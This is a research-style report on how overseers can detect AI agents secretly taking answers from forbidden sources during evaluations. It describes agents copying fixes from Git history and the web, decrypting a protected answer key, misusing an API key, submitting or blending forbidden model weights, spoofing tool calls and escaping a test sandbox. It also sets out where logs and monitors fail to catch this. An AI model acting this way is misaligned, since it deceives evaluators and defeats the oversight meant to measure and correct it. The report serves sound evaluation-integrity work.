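# Detecting when an AI agent secretly hands its work to a forbidden tool, source or model

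## What covert outsourcing is and what an overseer can observe

Covert outsourcing happens when an AI agent gets a result from a resource that the rules of its task forbid and presents the result as its own work. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running programs, opening files and searching the web. The forbidden resource can be a program, a file, a website, a stored answer, a person or another model. The overseer is whoever has to judge how the agent did the work, such as a laboratory testing a new model, an employer or the organiser of a programming contest.

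Suppose an overseer asks an agent how many ways twelve queens can be placed on a twelve-by-twelve chessboard so that none attacks another. The agent's machine has a constraint solver, a ready-made program for puzzles of this kind, but the instructions tell the agent to work out the number without it. The agent answers 14,200, which is correct. It may have written and run a short search program, or remembered the number from training, since mathematicians have known it for a long time. It may have found the number on a website that lists integer sequences, or in a results file that an earlier run left in the working folder. It may have asked another model and copied the reply, or it may have run the forbidden solver. The answer is the same in every case, so the overseer can't tell from it alone which method the agent used.

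Real tests have the same problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent that repairs a bug may have understood the code, or it may have copied the repair from the project's stored history of changes. It may also have recalled the repair from memory. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every frontier model it tested on the benchmark's bug-fixing tasks could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

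How a model got its answers can make a large difference to an evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were marked as failures and more than 270 hours when they were marked as successes. METR's "cheating" includes exploiting bugs in the test as well as borrowing answers. In one of its examples of borrowing, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

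### How an agent's work leaves a record

A language model on its own only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. To run a command, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together.

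The commands usually run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. The transcript is the full log of instructions, messages, tool calls, tool outputs and any reasoning the model made visible. The model writes this reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers.

The model writes the messages and chain of thought in this log. The harness records which tool calls it ran and what they returned, so that part of the log does not depend on what the model says it did.

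### Three conditions

An agent covertly outsources work when it gets the work from a resource the rules forbid and does not disclose using that resource.

Agents routinely delegate work, mostly with permission, so a call to another model proves little by itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Some of the scoring ran through OpenAI's paid service, so the agents had a working access key, which they were allowed to use only for the supplied evaluation script. An agent that broke this rule by having an OpenAI model write training examples used the same key and the same kind of connection to the same company as the permitted scoring did.

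Tampering with the grader doesn't count as covert outsourcing, because the forbidden resource must have supplied the work. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes cases from the logs of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST. It distinguishes "solution contamination", where a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Covert outsourcing in tests is almost always solution contamination. In one case of grader gaming, GPT-4o had to hang a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It used a shortcut of its own instead, flooding the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system accepted that.

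An agent that makes a number up has not outsourced anything either. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag, used LLM judges, which are language models that read a run and decide whether it broke a rule. The judges' instructions explicitly exempt invented flags. By contrast, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) can mark a run as "gamed" when a correct value appears in no program output and in nothing the agent read, and it labels most such values fabricated. That label may be too strong, because an agent would not arrive at a value like 14,200 by guessing, and a correct value with no visible source could as easily have come from memory or from arithmetic the model never wrote down.

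A model cannot set aside what it learned in training, so a rule against using memory would be hard to follow and even harder to check. CAISI distinguishes training contamination, where test problems or answers are present in the training data, from run-time leakage, where the agent gets the answer while it is working. Recall is covert outsourcing only if the rules plainly exclude stored answers, but an overseer must always consider it because it is the main innocent explanation for an answer with no apparent source.

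Disclosure is a matter of degree. In one PostTrainBench run, the model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train the model it had, then submitted a ready-made one that the rules excluded. It admitted this in a note inside its script, which an overseer who looked only at the submission would have missed. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, recorded rule-breaking and disclosure separately on coding tasks where a test contradicted the written specification. It estimates that the agent's final report told the user about the contradiction in about 51% of cheating episodes, with a wide margin (38% to 65%), compared with about 83% of honest ones. An automatic keyword search had put the figure for cheating episodes at 19%, so a crude check can make an agent look far more secretive than it was.

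### Attempt and success, exposure and use

Many attempts at covert outsourcing fail. Hamin and Edelman report that looked-up solutions accounted for at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's reviewers found that attempts at unintended solutions were much more common. Other evaluators count attempts as violations. Under the judging rules in *Every Model Cheats*, searching for a published walkthrough is a violation even if the agent then fails the task. A failed search is only an attempt at outsourcing, because the resource supplied nothing, so a rate that counts attempts will be higher than one that counts only successes.

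Exposure means that a forbidden route was open, and use means that a particular run took it. If the results file is in the working folder, every run of the chessboard task is exposed. Only some runs will open the file, and an agent might open it after its own program has printed 14,200. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in its tasks, likewise distinguishes coming across a lead from cheating, such as deliberately reading the reference coordinates.

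Even if a log shows the agent reading the answer, its success may not have depended on that answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested for this dependence by giving a model the same question under three conditions: with only the information the test authorised, with added access to a source containing the correct answer, and with added access to a closely matched source containing a wrong one. If extra material helped regardless of the answer it contained, both sources would raise the score. Across three fairly small models, scores with the correct source were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher than with the wrong source, so success did track the supplied answer. Some of that gap may be due to wrong answers misleading the models. Luo and Peng also note that these averages do not establish what caused the result in any single run.

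### The wording of the rule

The chessboard instructions ban the solver but do not mention websites. An overseer who wanted to see the agent do the work itself would call looking up the answer online cheating, while someone reading the instructions literally could reply that they don't forbid it.

CAISI found that some of its own instructions were too broad and others were missing. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the example of CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through one publicly catalogued flaw. Under the old prompt, the agent was "only allowed to use the information, files, and machine instances provided", and trying to look up public exploits or further details of the flaw would mean failure. The evaluators thought it perfectly reasonable for an agent to download the target program's source code and study it, because human vulnerability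 researchers do the same. Taken literally, the old rule forbade this, so an agent that did it without mentioning it would have looked like a covert outsourcer.

The new rule lets the agent download and inspect the source code, but still forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploit code "on the internet (or through any tool)". An agent could run the same download command under the old prompt or the new one, but only the new one clearly allows it. Another new rule requires the agent to cause the damage through the described flaw, a requirement the old prompt never stated. CAISI also found that its transcript review raised fewer false alarms with the improved prompts, though it gives no figure.

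The Cybench prompt did not tell models that they could not look up flags or walkthroughs, but CAISI counted such lookups as cheating anyway. NIST explains that "the violation of the evaluator's intent" is what matters for a measurement's validity, regardless of what the model understood. *CheatBench* applies a stricter standard and holds the agent to the common-sense norms that an assignment establishes. Either approach is sound for deciding whether to trust a score, since a copied flag does not measure hacking skill, whatever the prompt said. But an accusation that an agent broke a rule is far stronger if the rule was written down. METR adds that the exact wording of task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

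None of this requires bad faith. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, and uses the word "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". Sediqin and colleagues use "gamed" to mean only that they could trace no computation. Showing that an agent knew it was cheating takes separate evidence, which is sometimes plentiful. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), two judges coded what cheating agents had recognised and what they then told the user, and found that nearly all of the agents knew what they were doing.

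### What each kind of evidence can show

An agent's output is the weakest evidence of how it did the work. Sediqin and colleagues describe two runs that both got full marks, although one had copied its answer from the task prompt. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents, built on models that are now old, to open files one at a time. They agreed, then handled the whole set in a single batched call. Nine people who read only the agents' text correctly identified none of the fifteen sessions in which the agent had obeyed. Shin goes too far in offering a proof that no reader of the text could ever do better, because the theorem behind it limits how much a text can reveal about an agent's actions but does not make that amount zero. Scoring by outcome can also miss the reverse fault, in which an agent does work itself that it was required to hand to a tool. *Willful Disobedience* (2026)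 found agents that did sums in prose instead of using the calculator the rules required.

Transcripts show far more, but they have gaps. A tool call that runs a script may appear as one line, and if the script fetches a web page and prints only the final number, the transcript shows only that number. Some steps involve no tool. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an experiment in which a calculator returns a corrupted value, such as 29 instead of 30, and the model continues with 30 without a second call or any comment. The log doesn't show where the 30 came from. Logs can also be faked, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites an investigation by Wijk and colleagues in which about 7% of transcripts contained spoofed tool calls.

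Host events are the program starts and file accesses that the machine's operating system can record. They can detect the script that reads the leftover file, and they would show the solver starting. Network records show which outside machines the agent contacted, but encryption usually hides what was sent and received. Neither kind of record shows what happens inside the model.

An agent's chain of thought sometimes reveals where its work came from. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had recalled, in its reasoning, roughly which release of a software library introduced a parameter that the task never mentioned. But a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating doesn't rule it out, since AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it and did not reliably admit it when asked.

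Simply repeating a task helps less than one might expect. In tests of five agents, Sediqin and colleagues found that between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial and fail over five identical runs, so an unstable result is not evidence of outsourcing, and an agent that looks up its answer can give the same one every time. Repeated runs become useful when the overseer blocks one route and checks whether the agent still produces the answer. Even then, a capable agent may do the work honestly once it has no alternative, so a right answer on the second run does not show that the first was honest.

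| Evidence | Computed | Looked up online | Read from a leftover file | Recalled from training | Got from another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | No | No | No | No | No |
| Transcript | Yes, if it includes the program and its output | Yes, unless a script hides the request | Yes, unless a script hides the read | Only by the lack of any other source | Yes, unless a script hides the call |
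| Host events | Shows the program running | Shows the program that made the request | Shows the file opening | No | Shows a model running on the same machine |
| Network traffic | No | Shows the site contacted | No | No | Shows the service contacted, though permitted calls may look the same |
| Reasoning | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, and often the only direct sign | Sometimes |
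| Repeated runs, one route closed each time | Answer should survive | Answer may disappear without web access | Answer may disappear without the file | Answer should survive, as if computed | Answer may disappear without access to the model |

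## Agents that fetched the answer instead of working it out

Answers that an agent could copy are common in AI testing because many benchmarks reuse old problems, such as bugs programmers fixed years ago or puzzles from past competitions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts run-time leakage by what stood between the agent and the answer. The answer may be in the test environment or on the open web, or the agent may have to break through the environment's isolation to get it. The paper adds that such leakage is a property of a particular run, not of a benchmark. One evaluator may run a test with internet access and another without, so the people who wrote the test can't certify it as free of leakage.

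### Published solutions

The hacking puzzles in Cybench come from past competitions, and competitors often post write-ups of their solutions. CAISI used a language model to search its old Cybench logs for puzzles solved from online solutions, and had people check the successes the model reported. Across 40 tasks, CAISI found three instances by GPT-5 and one by o3. In CAISI's example, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs from the command line, searched them for the prefix of that competition's flags, and submitted the string it found. CAISI found no such success by the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The search may have missed cases, and the counts are not rates because some models had more tries at each task than others.

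CAISI realised that agents had also found a leaked Cybench solution without needing the internet. Someone had accidentally included the solution string in a task's configuration file, which the agents could open.

A correct flag with no working attack in the log is a strong sign that the model copied or recalled the flag rather than guessed it. Every model in CAISI's comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

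### Later versions of the same code

In SWE-bench Verified, agents must repair real bugs in open-source libraries. The libraries' programmers have since fixed these bugs, so newer versions of the code contain the answers. CAISI had left internet access on for this benchmark because agents needed to install supporting software. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 used the connection to read a later version of the code it was supposed to fix. CAISI reports that o3 went to GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and also installed the newest release of a library and read the source on its own machine. In one log, o3 wrote that it would download the human fix for "a lesson".

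An agent could also get the repair without any connection. Each task comes with a copy of the project as it was just before the repair, including its history in Git, the program most software projects use to record changes, or "commits". In some copies, the history still held later commits, including the repair, so an agent that listed the full history could read the answer. The benchmark's maintainers had written code to remove the later commits, but it missed some.

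*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of this loophole that a user filed on SWE-bench's public issue page in 2025, and notes that the same leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark that followed. CAISI searched its logs after other users had reported the problem. It found that Opus 4 had read later commits in some runs, including a commit that changed the tests for the bug it was working on, but never found the model reading the fix itself.

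Members of the SWE-bench team said at the time that the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, although nobody had an automatic way to check the old logs, which were public. SWE-bench (2025) compared the submitted repairs, also public, with the human ones, ignoring comments and any files that the human repair had not touched. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's repairs contained the human repair word for word. No submission exceeded 13% except Honeycomb, at 78.7%. Honeycomb's submission held 2,236 repairs for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and only 3.2% of the 500 that counted contained the human repair. Most of the extra repairs were probably the human ones, uploaded by mistake. The team planned to question any future submission above 20%.

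That check would catch wholesale copying, but an agent could copy dozens of repairs without reaching 20%, and a reworded copy would not match. A match doesn't prove copying either. The model may have reproduced the repair from its training data, or the bug may have had one obvious one-line solution.

Later audits of the logs found far more copying. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without giving it the pass or fail results. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the repair instead of deriving it. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the repair or the corrected file on the public web, and in 9% it extracted the repair from the Git history. When Jain blocked both routes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%,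 while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5. But Composer's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as marketing.

Agents can find the answers even to a test built from a company's own code. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes such a test at Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents. During a routine audit, one solution looked suspiciously close to the original. The log showed that the agent had searched the project's proposed changes, found the finished one and copied it. Superconductor then audited 339 runs. All of them had used Git, but only 49 had retrieved the real solution, so a Git command in a log is weak evidence of cheating unless a reviewer checks what it returned. In 32 of the 49,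 the agent reused the solution directly, and in the other 17 it read the solution and relied on it while writing its own.

Models also copy answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward when it succeeds. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models taking repairs from Git history and copying finished code from leftover build folders. Rewarding this copying teaches a model to look for the answer.

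### The benchmark's own dataset

An agent with built-in search may find the test itself. Researchers publish datasets on the website Hugging Face, including benchmarks with their answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the evaluation company Scale AI. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if any source was a Hugging Face copy of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

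In one log, an agent worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the one in a stranger's upload of the exam, and submitted the uploaded answer.

Agents scored higher on the contaminated questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and 20 for another. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The simple comparison can also miss an effect. On GPQA it showed no benefit from finding the dataset, but blocking the site revealed an effect for one of the agents. The effect on a whole benchmark is small, since a 15% fall on 3% of the questions changes the total by less than one point, but that can still matter when leading models have similar scores.

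In the same study, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. Han and colleagues suspect that those agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, the difference came from the tools rather than from any restraint by the models.

Matching web addresses is a crude way to find this kind of leak. It flags dataset pages that show no answers and misses answers on forums and exam-preparation sites, so an agent that retrieves few Hugging Face links may still retrieve many leaked answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used an LLM judge to decide whether the text an agent retrieved contained the answer. Against human labels on one medical benchmark, the judge caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent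 they mainly studied retrieved explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. In a separate sample from another medical exam, Gemini's research agent visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, the figure for a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of those questions, so copied answers can't explain the whole increase. Their estimate also includes questions for which the search only found pages related to the benchmark, and they assume that those questions were no easier than the others.

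### A protected answer key

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its publishers encrypted the answers so that a search engine would not show them in plain text. In 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection system flagged "unintended solutions". The system flagged 11 answers, or 0.87%, in a set-up where several agents worked together on each question.

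In two of these cases the model looked for the answer key. The Decoder reports that the model suspected it was being tested and worked through a list of known benchmarks to identify which one. It ruled out one candidate after checking 122 of that benchmark's questions, then sent sub-agents to search for BrowseComp and its encryption method. The method and the password were both in public code, and the model wrote its own program to apply them. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

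Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and ran the 11 questions again. Eight answers were still right, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

When one agent worked alone, the improved system flagged three answers, or 0.24%. This is weak evidence that teams of agents are more than three times as likely to find leaked answers, although that is plausible because they make more searches. Anthropic describes the three single-agent answers as additional ones that its original system had missed, so 0.24% may leave out cases that system had already caught. The gap is also much smaller for the related model Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic reports 11 flagged multi-agent answers and 9 additional single-agent ones.

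### An open route, a hard task and a grader that sees only the answer

In all of these cases the agent had a way to reach the answer, and the grader checked only the result. The evaluators had usually provided that access for another reason. CAISI's agents needed the internet to install software, Superconductor's needed Git for normal programming, and there would be little point in testing a search agent without search.

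Some evidence suggests that agents look for the answer when a task is too hard for them. Jain found that attempts to find the answer became more frequent when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a reported bug, but its copy of the program was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution.

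Many agents copied answers they could have produced anyway. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved, and that 237 of those successes held up once GitHub was blocked. On BrowseComp, 8 of the 11 flagged multi-agent answers held up for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 11 for Sonnet 4.6. Jain's figures suggest the same, because 63% of the successes involved retrieving the repair but the score fell by only 14 points. Looking up the answer may often be the quickest way to finish. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers that held up could also have come from training.

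An overseer who assumes that agents copy only when they can't solve a problem themselves, and therefore reviews only surprising successes, would miss most of the copying on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Whether the agents broke a rule

Under the definition used here, most of Scale AI's cases are leakage that spoils a measurement but not covert outsourcing, because no rule forbade the source. The Perplexity agents had search switched on by default and received the same prompts as models without it, so nothing told them to avoid pages that contained the test. They also often wrote in their reasoning that they had found the answer in a dataset. Arguably, they did what they were asked, like a programmer who is told to fix a bug and sensibly uses a fix the project's maintainers have already made. The cases still count as cheating under NIST's test, which is based on the evaluator's intent.

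Decrypting the BrowseComp answer key is harder to defend. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can search the web, so searching was allowed. But the publishers had encrypted the answers, clearly because they did not want test-takers to read them, and the model had worked out which test it was taking before it decrypted them.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tested whether agents copy less when the prompt clearly forbids it. It left a solution where the agent could open it and varied how explicitly the prompt ruled out using it. GPT-5.6 Sol took the solution in 6 of 88 runs under the least explicit of four prompts, in 4 of 87 under the next, and in none under the two most explicit. For this model, at least, the lack of a clear rule seems to explain much of the copying.

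Other models used files from the folder that held the solution, despite an explicit ban on reading it. GLM-5.2 ran the solution script, then reasoned that the instruction "says don't read content, not don't run". Gemini 3.1 Pro copied one of the grader's input files out of the same folder. An overseer therefore can't rely on a written rule to prevent copying.

### Which routes evaluators have closed

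SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits from its task environments and, according to Jain, did further clean-up in early 2026. Old copies stayed in use, including the ones in which Jain found agents reading the history. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two Poolside models, found that all four of the agent benchmarks it used could leak solutions through Git history or web search. Poolside removed the history and sent its corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers. But *Maco-RL*, published in November 2026, describes a model reading a fix from the Git history of a SWE-bench task before the developers cleaned the environment. An overseer therefore needs to know which copy of the benchmark a score came from.

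Superconductor now removes everything after the starting point from the Git history and blocks GitHub with a network rule. Rajendhran's team found no sign of the later commits in the logs of the repeat runs, although two agents noticed that the history had been cut short and tried to fetch more. The most contaminated set-up, which ran the model Grok 4.5, dropped from first place to eighth in the ranking.

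For code lookups on the web, the strictest remedy in these cases is to cut the agent off from everything except the model that drives it. Dan and colleagues did this for SWE-Bench Pro V2. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it had downloaded the project it was working on. The restriction prevented all of this and also blocked a request that Gemini had disguised as traffic to its own model. Jain's looser setup still let agents install software from approved package sites. That may leave open one of the routes CAISI found, in which o3 installed the newest release of a library and read the fix inside it.

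Evaluators who want to test web search can't cut off the web, so they block known sources of answers. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, and Anthropic added the pages behind its flagged answers to a blocklist. A blocklist covers only leaks that someone has already found. Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later copies and discussions had been helping. The filter depends on page dates, which are sometimes missing.

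Isolation can also fail. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym worked out that Hugging Face held the test's solutions, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said it did, while an independent investigation found the models were attacking the scoring system.

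## Agents that used another model's work or ready-made software

An agent can have another model or a software library do the work afresh rather than fetch a stored answer. This is harder to detect by comparison. An overseer can check a copied bug fix against the published one, but text that another model has just written has no published original. Comparison works again when the agent submits a ready-made product, because the overseer can find the same product in public.

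### The rules of PostTrainBench

Some of the clearest cases come from PostTrainBench, which tests agents on post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but follows instructions poorly. Rank and colleagues gave each agent one of four small base models, a test on which to improve the model's score, a single H100 GPU (a processor used for training AI) and ten hours. The agents could search the web but got no starter code or training data.

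The developers of all four base models also publish finished, "instruction-tuned" versions that anyone can download. Across the seven tests, these models averaged 51.1%, the untouched base models 7.5%, and the models trained by the best agent 23.2%. In a later version of the paper, Rank and colleagues put the best agent at 27.9%. An agent could therefore score nearly twice that by submitting the instruction-tuned models as its own work.

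The rules allowed each agent to train only the model it was given, and specifically banned downloading the instruction-tuned version. They also banned changing the scoring script and training on the test's questions or answers. Otherwise, agents could use any data and methods, including training examples they wrote themselves. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made up patients' questions and suitable replies to train its model for a medical test.

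The judge was another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. It read the code from each run, which its instructions described as the work of a "student", and decided whether the code trained on test data or used a forbidden model. Any run it flagged got the base model's score. The student could download other models to look at or test, but could not train them, investigate their internals or put them in the submission folder.

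The judge's instructions covered model substitution but didn't mention misuse of OpenAI's paid service. The judge also worked from code, not from the submitted weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. If an agent downloaded a finished model and copied it into the folder with a couple of typed commands, there might be no code for the judge to find.

### Breaking a rule after acknowledging it

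GPT-5.1 Codex Max misused its OpenAI scoring key while training Qwen3-4B-Base for a creative-writing test. About two and a half hours in, the agent wrote that generating training data with OpenAI's service was disallowed, and it switched to open datasets. Over the next few hours, it trained several models that all produced garbled text. At about seven hours, with about three left, it considered using the service to create 200 to 500 writing examples in several languages. It then ran a script that called GPT-4o mini, and this time it didn't mention the rule.

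Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited text a model can consider at once. Harnesses often shorten the earlier parts of long sessions to make room. This would explain why the agent didn't mention the rule the second time, but the agent might instead have ignored the rule after hours of failure. An overseer could check which happened if the harness had saved the exact text it sent to the model just before the call. If the rule was missing from that text, the agent probably didn't break it knowingly, although the training data was still unauthorised.

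The overseer could also have caught the agent by checking the bill. Rank and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade the writing, but the agent called GPT-4o mini, so a bill itemised by model would have shown charges for a model that the grading did not use. An agent that used the grading model to write its examples would have been harder to catch, because the overseer would have had to notice the extra calls or read their contents.

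### Submitting a finished model

Kimi K2.5 gave up on training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and submitted Qwen3-1.7B, a ready-made model from the same developer. An agent can easily download the forbidden model by mistake if it leaves "Base" off the name, but the admission in Kimi K2.5's script rules out an accident here.

Claude came close to the same violation in another run. It noticed that the finished Qwen3-1.7B was good at function calling, the skill Claude had to train, but then reread its instructions and decided that it had to use the base model. Searching the transcripts for the forbidden model's name would flag both runs, although only Kimi K2.5 submitted that model.

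In early trials with a simpler prompt, Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues responded by changing the prompt and adding the judge. They report only one substitution after that, but because they made both changes, it's hard to know how much each one helped.

The audit of the newer agents produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Most of the flags were for training the assigned models on test data, which is a different violation from handing off the work. MiniMax M2.5, for example, loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorise them.

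PostTrainBench documents one substitution and one misuse of the OpenAI key, too few cases to estimate how common either is. The count of key misuse is especially uncertain because the judge had no instruction to look for it.

### Mixing in someone else's weights

An agent can also submit a model that is only partly someone else's. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran PostTrainBench's tasks with a twelve-hour limit and several harnesses, all using the model Kimi K3. In one run, the Kimi Agent Swarm harness trained several versions of Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, then averaged the weights of four of them. Averaging models that started from the same base often produces a working model, and this part of the run used only the agents' own training.

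The agents then added the official instruction-tuned model to the average. They tested several proportions and chose a mixture with 20% official weights as their submission for that stage. Because the weights were mixed, a search for exact copies of public models would have missed the submitted file.

### Comparing weights with public models

The most direct test for a substituted model is to compare the submitted weights with those of public models. An overseer can find an exact copy by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. But saving the same weights in a different format changes the hash, so comparing the weights' values directly is safer.

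A model's label is not enough to establish which model it is. In one PostTrainBench run, Gemini 3 Pro trained a SmolLM3 model, then edited its configuration to name a Qwen2 model so that the scoring script would use a different text format. It disclosed this in its final message. An agent could relabel a forbidden model just as easily.

To find a partial copy, an overseer can calculate how far the submission has moved from the base model towards the finished one. Treat each model as a long list of numbers, where B is the base model, F is the finished model and W is the submission. Then calculate:

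a = [(W − B) · (F − B)] / [(F − B) · (F − B)]

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. An untouched base model gives a = 0, and an exact copy of the finished model gives a = 1. A mixture of 80% the agents' own model and 20% the finished model gives 0.2 plus 0.8 times the score of the agents' own model. If the agents' training moved the weights in an unrelated direction, their own model scores close to zero, so the mixture scores about 0.2.

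An honestly trained model might not score exactly zero, because the agent and the developer both train the base model to follow instructions. The overseer would first need to score some honestly trained models to learn the normal range. A model with a small share of foreign weights could still score within that range. If an agent downloads the finished model and trains it a little more, the score should stay near 1, since a few hours of light training usually changes the weights only slightly.

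A stricter check is possible for submissions trained with LoRA, which many PostTrainBench agents used. LoRA leaves the base weights alone and learns a correction for each table of weights. The correction is the product of two much thinner tables, which greatly limits the patterns it can contain. If an agent says it used only LoRA, subtracting the base model's weights from the submitted model's should leave such a correction, apart from rounding. Mixing in a finished model would normally leave a far more complicated difference. This check would work for GPT-5.3 Codex, which used LoRA in virtually all its tasks, but often not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which retrained all the weights in about two-thirds of its tasks.

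Neither Rank and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report how often such comparisons are wrong. The comparison is easy to compute, but the overseer needs the right public model to compare against, so use of a private model would go undetected. The comparison also can't detect help that came in the form of training data. In the GPT-4o mini case, the submission would still have been derived from the right base model, so its weights would have looked legitimate.

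### Tracing a model back to its base

An overseer has to check that the submitted file came out of the training in the log, because a log can show training even when the agent submits another model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 post-training attempts, which averaged 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations each, so a submission with no record of any training would look suspicious. But neither of the Kimi cases would have stood out in this way. Kimi K2.5 tried repeatedly to train its model before it gave up, and the agents in Kimi Agent Swarm had trained four models before they added the official one.

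Du and colleagues built software that keeps this record. For each experiment, it stores the starting model, what the agent did to it and the resulting model, and agents cannot delete entries. Du and colleagues also instruct auditors to ask for the complete chain of earlier models, the training commands and any scripts that merged weights, with hashes where necessary. In the Kimi Agent Swarm case, an auditor with such a chain would see that the official model entered it just before submission.

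*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a system that prevents substitution by training only from the assigned base model. It also records a fingerprint of every data source, so an auditor can check what the model learned from. The competing agents in the same experiments had no built-in restriction, only an instruction in their prompts to use the assigned model.

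Du and colleagues tested whether a more structured harness reduces cheating, using Kimi K3 as the model throughout. With the ordinary Claude Code harness, 8.2% of submissions had at least one violation, compared with 32.9% with OpenAI's Codex harness. Adding the record-keeping software reduced these rates to 4.7% and 10.5%, respectively. The harness therefore seems to matter a great deal.

These rates cover twelve kinds of violation, the most common being changing how the evaluation ran, so they are not rates of outsourcing. Du and colleagues also report a rate of 0.0% for their own complete system. An AI auditor searched for violations and human experts rechecked all the ones it found, which should remove false alarms but would not reveal violations the auditor missed.

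### Training data from an unauthorised model

Some overseers allow agents to use other models, which makes unauthorised use harder to detect. Du and colleagues let their agents call a restricted set of outside models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Connecting to an AI service was therefore normal, so an auditor had to find out which model had written each set of training examples.

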